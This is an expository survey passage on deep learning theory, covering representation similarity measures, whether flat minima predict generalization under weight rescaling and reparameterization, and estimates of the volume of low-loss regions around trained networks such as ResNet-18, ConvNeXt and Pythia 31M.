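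One test resembles the marked photographs. It groups networks by how reliably an artificial shortcut revealed the label during training, then checks whether networks in the same group get higher similarity scores than networks in different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for ResNet-18 on images but 0.38 for the language model BERT on film reviews. The shortcuts were randomized in the test inputs, so relying on the shortcut was no longer equivalent to relying on the real content. The score of 1.00 is therefore only weak evidence that CKA could find a shortcut nobody had thought to randomize.

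For networks that differed only in their random seed, the measures correlated modestly with the difference in outputs. The highest correlation in the ResNet-18 example was 0.45. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to test measures that compare several layers at once, also finds that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task.

The right measure depends on how the answer will be used. Someone who will fit a new linear layer on top of a representation can often ignore invertible linear maps, because the new layer can undo them, but someone who will continue training the whole network should not ignore them. The choice of measure also affects claims that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that a rise in one similarity score does not imply that every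 aspect of the representation is converging. For example, if a network's representation of the four pictures changed from X to Y, its CKA with Z would rise from 0.71 to 0.9999, while its CCA with Z would stay at 0.5.

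## Whether flatness means anything under each standard

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if it rises quickly. Many researchers believe that networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning that they do almost as well on new data as on the training data. Flatness compares a change in loss with a distance between networks, so the meaning of this claim depends on how one measures that distance.

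### The original claim

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for flat minima in the 1990s on the basis of description length. In a passage that Dinh and colleagues quote, they described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays nearly constant. Weights in such a region can be rounded coarsely and still fit the data, so they take fewer bits to write down. A model that fits the data with a short description is less likely to have memorized quirks of the training set.

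*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) recounts that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's search for flat minima gave the smallest generalization gap (the difference between training and test performance) on two-class problems. The idea later inspired sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that tries to lower the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. SAM has improved many image classifiers.

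Dinh and colleagues distinguish three measures of flatness in this literature:

- the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within a tolerance
- the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, or its trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues
- the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum

### The rescaling argument

The loss L = ½(aw − 1)² has a minimum wherever aw = 1. The Hessian there is

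H = [[a², 1], [1, w²]]

The Hessian has eigenvalues 0 along the curve of minima and a² + w² across it. Its trace is therefore 2 for network A, at (w, a) = (1, 1), 100.01 for network B, at (10, 0.1), and about a million for a network at (1000, 0.001). All three networks compute the same function, so they generalize equally well.

The largest rise in loss within a fixed distance behaves similarly. The loss reaches at most 0.011 within 0.1 of A, but it reaches 0.50 within 0.1 of B, because lowering a by 0.1 turns B into the zero function.

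Volume fails in the opposite way, by making every minimum equally flat. With a tolerance of 0.005, A and B lie in the same low-loss region, the strip between aw = 0.9 and aw = 1.1. Each doubling of w adds about 0.139 to the strip's area, and w can double without limit, so the area is infinite.

Dinh and colleagues prove all of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and explain how to extend the arguments to deeper ones. Their argument about volume starts with a small low-loss box around a minimum where neither weight matrix is zero. Rescaling the layers turns this box into another low-loss box, whose volume can be made arbitrarily large if the two layers have different numbers of parameters. If the numbers are equal, the volume stays the same, but rescaling can produce infinitely many boxes that don't overlap.

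They also consider whether a few large eigenvalues might be harmless if most are small. In a deeper network, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. The number it may fail to enlarge is at most the number of parameters in the smallest layer. They could not find a similar construction for a measure that searches for the largest rise in loss only within a random subspace.

The description-length argument doesn't favour A over B either, if each weight can have its own precision. One can round the weight w ten times as coarsely at B as at A, but must round the weight a ten times as finely, so the total number of bits is the same. Flatness favours A only if both weights must have the same absolute precision.

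The rescaling argument proves that sharp minima with good generalization exist, but not that training finds them. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima ordinary training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. Training also can't settle at every equivalent minimum. Near a minimum, a gradient step of size η multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − ηh, where h is the eigenvalue, so the displacement grows if ηh is more than 2. Gradient descent is therefore stable at A for step sizes up to 1, but at B only up to about 0.02.

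Sharpness in the raw weights matters to someone who plans to train a network or round its weights, but it isn't a property of the function the network computes. If sharpness correlates with generalization, something about training must link the two.

### New coordinates and new networks

Discussions of this argument often confuse symmetries with changes of coordinates. A symmetry maps a network's parameters to a different point in the same parameter space, where the network computes the same function, while a change of coordinates describes the same point with different numbers. Kristiadi and colleagues separate the two problems and solve the one about coordinates.

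Suppose we describe the two-parameter network by p = w/10 and q = 10a. The loss becomes ½(pq − 1)², and A now has coordinates (0.1, 10). The trace of its Hessian is 100.01, the same as B's in the original coordinates, even though A is still the same network and only the units have changed.

Kristiadi and colleagues address this by tracking the metric, a matrix G that gives the squared length of a small step δ as δᵀGδ. In the original coordinates, ordinary distance has G = I, the identity matrix. Since w = 10p and a = q/10, the same distance in the new coordinates has a diagonal G with entries 100 and 0.01. They prove that the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H at a minimum do not depend on the coordinates, as long as one converts G correctly.

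| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of H, coordinates (w, a) | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace of H, coordinates (p, q) | 100.01 | 2 |
| Trace of G⁻¹H, either coordinates | 2 | 100.01 |

The correction removes the effect of the units but not the difference between A and B, which comes from a symmetry. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetry to future work.

A and B are equally sharp only under a metric that the symmetry preserves. One such metric measures each weight's change relative to its size, with 1/w² and 1/a² on the diagonal of G. The trace of G⁻¹H is then 2 for both networks. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) also separates the function from its representation, and attributes some of the loss surface's degeneracy to the representation.

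A change of coordinates can also create a new symmetry. Weight normalization, a common training technique, writes a weight vector as a length s times the direction of another vector v. Multiplying v by 10 leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Dinh and colleagues point out that every minimum is then equivalent to arbitrarily sharp minima and to arbitrarily flat ones.

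### Distance measured by outputs

Under the output standard, it is natural to measure distance with the Fisher information matrix F, which gives the KL divergence that a small step causes. In the two-parameter example on input 1, if the output is again the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, F and H are the same matrix wherever aw = 1. The trace of F is therefore also 2 at A and 100.01 at B, so replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix still gives different traces for two networks that compute the same function.

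What rescaling preserves is the length that F gives to matching steps. If a step from A changes both weights by 1%, the matching step from B also changes both by 1%, and F gives the two steps the same length. Using the weights themselves as the step gives the Fisher–Rao quantity

θᵀFθ = (2aw)²

It equals 4 at A, at B and everywhere else on the fiber.

However, we learn little about a minimum's surroundings from this number. In a ReLU network with k weight matrices and no biases, multiplying every weight by 1 + t multiplies the output by (1 + t)ᵏ. With unit-variance outputs, θᵀFθ is therefore k² times the average squared output, so we could calculate it from the outputs and the number of layers without knowing the weights.

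We could instead measure sharpness by how fast the loss rises per unit of output change, which for a small step δ is the ratio of δᵀHδ to δᵀFδ. Where H and F coincide, this ratio is 1 in every direction that changes the outputs, and both quantities are zero in every other direction, so no such minimum is sharper than any other by this measure. These minima can then differ only in the number of independent directions that change the outputs, which is 1 for both A and B. The learning coefficient is half this number if all the other directions leave the loss exactly unchanged.

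H and F coincide at A and B because both networks fit the data exactly. In general, H has a second term, which multiplies each error by the curvature of the output. That term is zero when the errors are zero, and it averages to zero when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. At other minima the ratio can vary. But the behavioural loss, which compares a network's outputs with the anchor's, has no errors at the anchor, so its Hessian there is 2F and the ratio is 2 in every relevant direction for every network. Sharpness measured entirely by outputs therefore can't distinguish good networks from bad ones.

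F is singular, so it isn't a valid metric, as Kristiadi and colleagues note. For transformers, Wang and Wang use ordinary Euclidean distance to resolve the degeneracy along the symmetry directions. Damping is another remedy, but it makes A and B differ again. If we add 1 to each diagonal entry of F, the largest eigenvalue of (F + I)⁻¹H is 0.67 at A and 0.99 at B.

### Relative flatness

Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed a different repair in 2021. They split the generalization gap into two parts: how well the training examples represent the whole distribution, and how robust the network is to changes in its features, which are the activations at a chosen layer. Their measure of the second part, relative flatness, multiplies the curvature of the loss with respect to one layer's weights by the size of those weights:

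κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · Trace(H_s,s′)

Here w_s is the row of weights that leads to output s, H_s,s′ is the part of the Hessian for rows s and s′, and the sum runs over all pairs of rows. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

In the two-parameter network, a is the last layer, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to a is w². So κ = a²w², which is 1 for both A and B. Raising a by 10% changes the output by the same amount as raising the hidden value by 10%. Relative flatness therefore describes how the loss responds to proportional changes in a representation, and is the closest measure of flatness under the internal-computation standard. Mason-Williams and colleagues note that relative flatness requires labels to stay constant near each example, so it doesn't apply directly to regression.

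If a flatness measure has the same value throughout a fiber, changing it requires changing the function. The claim that flatter minima generalize better then means that functions with a certain property generalize better, and the geometry of the weights is only a way to calculate that property. If the measure varies along a fiber, changing it within the fiber has no effect on generalization. In either case, no experiment can hold the function fixed and find that flatness improves generalization.

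### Geodesic sharpness

An older measure, adaptive sharpness, is the largest rise in loss when each weight can move in proportion to its size. With the total of these moves limited to 0.1, the rise is 0.0107 for both A and B. But proportional moves don't account for the symmetries of attention, which can mix the query and key weights and so change the size of every individual weight.

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, suspected that this was why sharpness had predicted generalization poorly in transformers. They calculate that these symmetries make half the parameters of a simple attention layer redundant. Their replacement, geodesic sharpness, involves four steps:

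- Choose a metric that the symmetries preserve, such as one that measures changes in a matrix relative to the matrix itself.
- Discard movement along the symmetries, and keep only directions perpendicular to it under that metric.
- From the trained weights, follow a geodesic in each remaining direction. A geodesic is the counterpart of a straight line under the metric, and the length of the starting step can be at most ρ.
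- Take the largest rise in loss at the ends of these paths, averaged over batches of training data.

For the two-parameter network, with the relative metric from earlier, moving along a geodesic multiplies both weights by the same factor. With ρ = 0.1, the largest rise in loss is 0.0115 at both A and B, close to the value from adaptive sharpness, which is an approximation that ignores the path's curvature. Nobody has an exact formula for the geodesics in attention layers, so da Silva and colleagues approximate them to second order and use adaptive sharpness for the other layers.

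They tested the measure on three collections of trained models. The first and simplest was 50 diagonal linear networks, which each multiply 200 inputs by coefficients uᵢvᵢ. The second was 72 vision transformers that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The third was 35 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

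The table gives Kendall's τ between sharpness and the generalization gap. τ is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A positive τ means that flatter models tend to generalize better.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, relative metric | Geodesic, second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
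| Vision transformers | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness gave stronger correlations in every row, and the two metrics largely agreed. On ImageNet, accounting for the symmetries strengthened the relationship between sharpness and generalization, but the direction was still the opposite of what was expected. A τ of −0.71 means the sharper model had the smaller generalization gap in about 85% of pairs. The BERT result has the expected sign but is less certain. With 35 unrelated models, chance alone would typically give a τ of about 0.12 in either direction.

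Da Silva and colleagues say that the measure is of limited use for prediction until someone can explain why the sign changes, and they suggest that the explanation involves the data. Their formula for diagonal networks supports this idea. With uncorrelated inputs and an exact fit, geodesic sharpness under the relative metric is proportional to the square of the function's largest coefficient. Functions with smaller coefficients aren't necessarily closer to the truth. In their experiment, 90% of the true coefficients were zero, so a good solution had to concentrate its weight on a few.

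### Sharper networks that generalize better

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared networks trained with and without regularization, meaning methods intended to prevent overfitting. They used weight decay, which penalizes large weights; augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images; and SAM. For each of ten random seeds, they trained every version for 100 epochs from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order. The table gives the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

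| Training | Test accuracy | Generalization gap (points) | Disagreement between seeds | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 28.1 | 28.2% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 28.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 16.8% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 16.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 12.1% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
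| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 6.9% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Every regularized version was sharper than the unregularized one by both measures. The most accurate version was the sharpest, and its networks agreed with each other most often. The paper's printed formula for the Fisher–Rao norm is not exactly the square root of θᵀFθ, so the column is useful only for comparing networks.

Greater sharpness did not always bring better results. Weight decay alone roughly doubled the Fisher–Rao norm and left accuracy unchanged. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, SAM raised the norm sevenfold and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the norm. Increasing SAM's search radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.05 to 0.25 raised accuracy to 83.5% and the norm to 8.7. At a radius of 0.5, the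 norm rose to 14.8 but accuracy fell to 62.9%.

The largest differences come from networks that had not reached a minimum that fits the training data exactly. Their training accuracy, calculated by adding the generalization gap to the test accuracy, was 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM, compared with 100% without regularization. For the vision transformer with augmentation, it was only about 74%. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, networks trained with SAM or weight decay alone did reach 100%, and they were still two to three times as sharp as the unregularized network by most of these figures.

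Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of a more complex function, with tighter boundaries between classes. In one test, they trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. The networks were sharper when the circles were closer together. Every network still classified all the test points correctly, so sharpness could not have been a sign of memorization in this case.

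In another test, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels, then measured sharpness using the original labels. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 with no random labels to 283 with all random labels. This result is harder to interpret because a network trained on random labels is not at a minimum of the loss on the original labels. Relative flatness does not depend on the labels when the last layer feeds a softmax, and it rose only from 34 to 47.

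Confidence is a simpler explanation for at least some of these results. For a yes-or-no output with probability p, the curvature with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the network becomes certain. Suppose a network without biases gives a training example a logit of 4, or a probability of 98.2%. Doubling its last-layer weights raises the logit to 8 and the probability to 99.97%. On that example, θᵀFθ and relative flatness both fall by a factor of about 13, but every top label stays the same.

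This is a weaker version of the rescaling argument, because doubling the last layer changes the function. Both measures can therefore change, but accuracy and the generalization gap in accuracy stay exactly the same. The unregularized ResNet-18 had a training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99.99% for the right label. Regularization often prevents such extreme confidence, and could make a network sharper for that reason alone. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained all the networks for the same number of epochs and did not match their training losses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of confidence from that of boundary complexity. They describe the causal relationship as unresolved.

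### Whether the results conflict

Mason-Williams and colleagues also varied the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the learning rate. The table shows test accuracy and relative flatness for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Batch size, learning rate | Accuracy, unregularized | Relative flatness, unregularized | Accuracy, augmentation and SAM | Relative flatness, augmentation and SAM |
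|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 0.001 | 72.0% | 35 | 90.8% | 4,971 |
| 128, 0.001 | 76.7% | 28 | 92.1% | 7,533 |
| 256, 0.01 | 83.8% | 17 | 93.1% | 1,173 |
| 128, 0.01 | 85.0% | 9 | 93.3% | 2,354 |

Among the unregularized networks, accuracy rises steadily as relative flatness falls, as the original claim predicts. But within every row, the regularized network is much sharper and also more accurate. Mason-Williams and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses the trend within them. Researchers could conclude that flat minima generalize better if they varied only the batch size and learning rate of unregularized networks, or the opposite if they varied only the regularization.

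The two papers' findings therefore agree more than their aims suggest. Da Silva and colleagues wanted to recover the link between sharpness and generalization, while Mason-Williams and colleagues wanted to question the preference for flatness, but both found that the sign of that relationship depends on which networks one compares. The ImageNet result resembles the comparison across types of regularization, since the 72 vision transformers were trained with different settings. The two results may still have different causes, because the papers use different measures and da Silva and colleagues' correlations don't separate the effect of each setting.

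Both results conflict with the claim that flatter minima generalize better regardless of task and training method, but they are compatible with a narrower claim about networks that share a task and a type of regularization. Someone choosing between two networks by their flatness would first need to know whether flatter networks of that kind generalize better or worse, which at present means measuring the test error of similar networks.

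## How large the region around a trained network is

Flatness describes how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a trained network in a given direction. Volume combines the widths in all directions into one number, so in high dimensions, small differences in width become very large differences in volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) calculates that a minimum twice as wide along every parameter has 2ⁿ times the volume, where n is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, 2ⁿ has about 301,000 digits.

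According to the volume hypothesis, trained networks generalize because training tends to find functions that occupy more of parameter space, and functions that generalize well occupy more of it than functions that don't.

Early evidence came from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019), which compared ordinary networks with ones deliberately trained to generalize badly. The bad networks were trained with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of images. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary ResNet-18 and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary network got 97.1% of the test images right and the poisoned one 28.2%. The low-loss regions around the good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around the bad ones.

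A small difference in width can produce that ratio. In a network with 270,000 parameters, like the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a region 9% wider in every direction has about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume.

### Which parameters count as one solution

A single setting of the parameters has no volume, and neither does a fiber such as the curve aw = 1. To give a function a volume, we have to include parameters that compute nearly the same function, and the result depends on how we group them.

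The network from the end of the section on equal loss fits its only training input for every value of b but gives 2 + b on input 2. Suppose b can be anything from −1 to 1 and the right answer on input 2 is 2, so only b = 0 is exactly right. How much of the range of b belongs to the right solution?

- It is all of it, if networks with the same training loss count as one solution.
- It is 10%, if a solution consists of the networks whose output on input 2 is within 0.1 of an anchor network's. But the wrong solution around b = 0.5 also gets 10%.
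- It is half, if every network with an error below 0.5 on input 2 counts as right.

The volume hypothesis concerns the total volume of all networks that generalize well, whereas Huang and colleagues measured regions around individual networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that small minima can add up to a large volume if there are many of them. Even if each good region were 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than each bad one, the bad regions would take up more space in total if there were more than 10,000 orders of magnitude more of them.

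### Star-shaped neighbourhoods

To group networks explicitly, Scherlis and Belrose choose an anchor network, a cost and a tolerance ε. A network belongs to the anchor's neighbourhood if the cost stays below ε along the whole straight line between the two. The neighbourhood is therefore the largest star domain in which the cost stays below ε, where a star domain is a set that contains the straight line from the anchor to each of its points.

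This excludes many networks that compute the same function. Network B, at (10, 0.1), has the same outputs as A, but halfway along the line between them the weights are (5.5, 0.55) and the output on input 1 is 3.025 instead of 1. If the output can differ from A's by up to 0.1, the full set of allowed parameters is a strip of infinite area, but its star-shaped part extends at most about 1.2 from A. Most networks that differ from the anchor only in how their hidden units are numbered are also likely to be outside its neighbourhood.

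The neighbourhood can be defined by a limit on the loss or on the average KL divergence from the anchor's outputs. Loss neighbourhoods relate more directly to the volume hypothesis, which concerns networks that fit the training data. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use KL because it needs no labels, is always zero at the anchor, and gives more compact neighbourhoods. They expect both kinds of neighbourhood to behave similarly, since the curvature of the loss is closely related to the Fisher matrix, which is the curvature of KL.

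To estimate the volume, they pick a random direction u and search for the distance r(u) at which the cost reaches ε. The volume is

V = ωₙ · average over u of r(u)ⁿ

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

This volume can be infinite. Some pixels are never used in the handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose tested, so the weights attached to those pixels can change without limit. They therefore weight each point by the Gaussian distribution from which the network's initial weights came. The "local volume" is then the probability that a random initialization would land in the neighbourhood.

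The Gaussian makes the volume finite, but the volume still depends on the scale of the weights. If each weight has a standard normal distribution, the density at B is about 10²¹ times lower than at A. A local volume therefore describes one setting of the weights, and the volume of a function would have to include the neighbourhoods of all the settings that compute it.

### Why the estimates are too low

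Averaging r(u)ⁿ would give the right answer with unlimited samples, but a few very long directions can account for nearly all of the volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 along half of its axes and radius 10 along the others. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius √10 ≈ 3.16. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit its length, so it nearly always meets the boundary at about 1.41. An estimate from one such direction is about 352 orders of magnitude too small, and averaging a hundred of them reduces that error only slightly.

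Scherlis and Belrose show that the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10ᵐ. So when two methods disagree by thousands of orders of magnitude, the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one.

They use this to test a correction called preconditioning, which samples more often along directions where the cost function rises slowly and divides by a factor to compensate for the uneven sampling. In the ellipsoid, stretching the samples tenfold along the long axes would give the exact volume every time. For real networks, stretching each parameter separately, according to an estimate of its curvature, worked best. The optimizer Adam already keeps a suitable estimate during training. Using the full matrix of curvatures hardly helped, which surprised them.

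Without preconditioning, the estimate largely measures sharpness. The squared radius in a random direction is about 2εn divided by the trace of the Fisher matrix, so a smaller trace gives a larger volume. Rescaling can change that trace without changing the function, as it does between A and B.

### Three networks

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to three networks, with a tolerance of 0.01 nats in most experiments.

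| Network | Parameters | Inputs used to measure KL |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto variant, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M, a language model | 31 million | 20 texts, 10,926 tokens in total |

For Pythia 31M, they estimate that the chance of drawing the trained network at random is

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

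which is one in a number with 360 million zeros. That comes to about 39 bits per parameter, although an ordinary single-precision number takes up only 32 bits. Part of the excess probably comes from underestimating the volume. Part may come from the Gaussian, which penalizes weights that training has made large: a weight five standard deviations from zero costs about 18 extra bits.

They also compared an ordinary ConvNeXt with a poisoned one. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This was true even when they measured KL on clean training images, where the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable. Local volume therefore contained information about generalization that the outputs on those images did not.

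For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only around step 30,000, when its performance on new images also became much worse. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first only slowed learning. Local volume generally shrinks as a network learns, so a large volume can also mean that a network has learned little. A useful comparison therefore requires networks that fit the training data about equally well.

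### The slope of n/2

For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume V followed a power law in the tolerance ε, with an exponent close to n/2. They found a similar result for the ConvNeXt at tolerances between 0.00001 and 0.01.

In the limit of small ε, this slope is the learning coefficient. A value of n/2 would mean that KL rises quadratically in every direction away from the network. Other researchers have consistently found learning coefficients below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference may come from their use of KL instead of the loss, or from the Gaussian, which limits the contribution of flat directions.

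The estimator itself could also produce this slope. Along a direction u, KL is about ½r²uᵀFu for small r, where F is the Fisher matrix, so it reaches ε at

r(u) = √(2ε / uᵀFu)

Every sampled radius then grows as √ε, so its nth power grows as ε^(n/2), and so does the average. The number of flat directions doesn't affect this, because a random direction almost never lies within them. If 500 of a network's 1,000 parameters have no effect on the outputs and the others have quadratic effects, the true slope is 250, but sampling gives 500. Preconditioning with a fixed set of stretches doesn't change this.

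Pythia 31M provides a check, because many of its parameters could not have affected the measured KL. Its input layer stores a separate vector of 256 parameters for each of about 50,000 tokens. The test texts contained 10,926 tokens in total, so they used at most that many vectors. The unused vectors hold at least about 10 million parameters, all of them flat. That leaves at most about 20 million other parameters, so for small tolerances the true slope is at most half that, or about 10 million, whereas n/2 is about 15 million.

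The Gaussian can't explain the difference. Under the Gaussian, each flat direction makes a finite contribution to the volume, but that contribution doesn't shrink with ε, so it adds nothing to the slope. The measured slope shows that KL was quadratic along the sampled directions, but it can't be used to count the free directions.

### Loss and behavioural learning coefficients

The learning coefficient also depends on whether it is measured with the training loss or the behavioural loss, which compares a network's outputs with the anchor's. A network with one parameter can have a lower coefficient for the behavioural loss than for the training loss, even though the behavioural loss is stricter. This contradicts Bushnaq and colleagues' conclusion that the behavioural loss can't have the lower coefficient.

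Suppose the network uses the same weight twice, so that its output on input 1 is w², and the right answer is −1. The squared error is

(w² + 1)² = 1 + 2w² + w⁴

The loss has its minimum of 1 at w = 0. The excess loss is 2w² + w⁴, and near zero the first term dominates. The excess is below ε when w is within about √(ε/2) of zero, so the training coefficient is ½. The behavioural loss around w = 0 is w⁴, which is below ε when w is within ε^(1/4) of zero, so the behavioural coefficient is ¼. At ε = 0.0001, w can move by about 0.007 under the training loss and by 0.1 under the behavioural loss.

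The training loss rises faster because the network has an error at its minimum. If e is the error and Δf the change in output, the squared error changes by

2eΔf + (Δf)²

The behavioural loss contains only the second term. Here e = 1 and Δf = w², so the first term contributes 2w².

Bushnaq and colleagues' argument does hold for the sets of networks where each loss exactly equals its value at the anchor. Every network that matches the anchor's outputs on the data also has the anchor's training loss, so the set with matching outputs lies inside the set with equal training loss. In the example, both sets contain only w = 0. The coefficients differ because they also depend on how quickly each loss rises outside these sets.

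If both losses are quadratic in every direction that isn't free, as in the linear network from the section on equal loss, counting the free directions is enough to compare their coefficients, and the behavioural coefficient can't be the lower of the two. If the anchor fits the data perfectly, e is zero for every example, so the two squared losses are the same function and have the same coefficient.

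For squared error, the behavioural coefficient is also always at least half the training coefficient, λ. If the behavioural loss is below ε, the root-mean-square change in output is below √ε, so the excess training loss is at most 2E√ε + ε, where E is the root-mean-square error at the anchor. The behavioural neighbourhood at tolerance ε therefore lies inside a training-loss neighbourhood whose tolerance is proportional to √ε. The volume of that larger neighbourhood shrinks as ε^(λ/2), apart from logarithmic factors, which gives the lower limit of λ/2. In the example with w², the behavioural coefficient is exactly λ/2.

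### The effective parameter count

At a chosen tolerance, the coefficient λ(ε) is the slope of log V against log ε at that point. Bushnaq and colleagues' effective parameter count is twice this slope for the behavioural loss:

N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε)

The earlier example, 0.01w² + w⁴, is the paper's loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1. The two terms both equal c⁴ when w² = c², so the coefficient is about ½ for ε far below c⁴ and about ¼ for ε far above it. The paper misprints this threshold as c^(1/4). For c = 0.1, c^(1/4) is about 0.56 and c⁴ is 0.0001, and the exact values confirm that the coefficient changes around 0.0001.

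| Tolerance ε | λ(ε) | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.50 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that this is the number of parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour down to a noise level of ε, in a representation without redundancy. Taken literally, Pythia's slope of n/2 would mean that every parameter counts, including the 10 million that the test texts never used. An estimator that measures random directions is therefore unsuitable for counting these parameters.

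One way to choose the tolerance is to minimise the length of a message. Urdshals and colleagues imagine a sender who transmits a network, then a dataset encoded using that network's predictions. The length of the first part is the logarithm of the ratio between the total volume of parameter space and the volume of the network's KL neighbourhood. A coarser tolerance shortens this part but makes the predictions less accurate, so each example needs a longer code. The total message is shortest when the tolerance is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

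Taken literally, that rule would make 0.01 nats suitable for about 100 examples, far fewer than any language model trains on. The proof assumes the architecture can match the true distribution of the data exactly. In that case the excess loss is a KL divergence from the best network, so measuring loss or outputs gives the same coefficient.

### Flat oceans

*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) constructs free directions explicitly instead of relying on sampling to find them. A flat ocean is a convex region around a trained network in which the outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly constant. Convex means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it, which is a stricter condition than being a star domain.

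They start from a simplified "frozen" network. For ReLU networks, this means that each hidden unit stays on or off for each input, as it was in the trained network, even when the weights change. The outputs are then polynomials in the weights, which makes it possible to find changes that leave them exactly the same using linear algebra. Within one layer, such changes can arise in several ways:

- Some directions in a layer's input never occur in the dataset, so the weights for those directions have no effect.
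- Later layers may ignore some changes in a layer's activations.
- A unit's incoming weights matter only for the inputs on which the unit is active. If a unit has 65 incoming parameters and is active on 20 images, those images impose at most 20 conditions, which leaves at least 45 free directions.

Changes to separate layers that are harmless alone may not be harmless together. If a linear network has output aw and both weights are zero, changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, but changing both does not. Lanzillotta and Hofmann therefore go through the network layer by layer and keep only changes that are compatible with those already chosen. They then return to the real network, where units can switch on and off, and measure how far the weights can move before the outputs change noticeably.

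Their main results on volume come from 25,418-parameter networks with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained on MNIST for 500 epochs. On 10,000 training images, the construction gave an average of 4,088 free dimensions across three seeds, or 16% of the total.

They then moved each network in random directions and recorded the root-mean-square change in its outputs. Within the ocean, the median change stayed below 0.001 out to a distance of 1. In generic directions, it stayed below 0.001 only out to 0.003, so the ocean's typical radius was about 300 times as large. They tested only a sample of directions at a fixed set of distances, so a few directions might change the outputs much sooner. A stricter test gave 95% confidence that at least 90% of the ocean's directions were safe at every tested distance up to 0.316.

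In 4,088 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume more than 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than a ball of radius 0.003. Sampling random directions would miss nearly all of this difference, because almost every random direction has a large component outside the ocean and reaches the tolerance at a distance of about 0.003.

The size of the region around a trained network depends strongly on the architecture. In the second hidden layer, the share of parameters that were free rose from 6.7% in networks 32 units wide to 87.9% in networks 256 units wide, but it fell to zero in the deepest networks. Much of this freedom comes from units that never activate. After 500 epochs, 75 to 86 of the 128 units in the last hidden layer of the 128-unit-wide networks were inactive on every image.

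Lanzillotta and Hofmann tested whether the region defined by one dataset persists when new inputs are added. They added another 10,000 images to the original set and examined single layers of the 128-unit networks. When the new images came from the same distribution, between 93.8% and 99.0% of the free dimensions in the hidden layers remained free. Nearly all remained free even when the new inputs were pure noise. A smaller share remained free in the output layer, and that share varied more between seeds.

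They also compared the ocean with the directions in which the loss has no measurable curvature, and found that these directions lay almost entirely within the ocean. So in these networks, flat directions of the loss nearly always left the outputs unchanged. This might not hold for networks with larger errors, because these networks fitted their training data almost exactly after 500 epochs, and the training loss and the behavioural loss are the same when the fit is exact.

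### Volume at a distance

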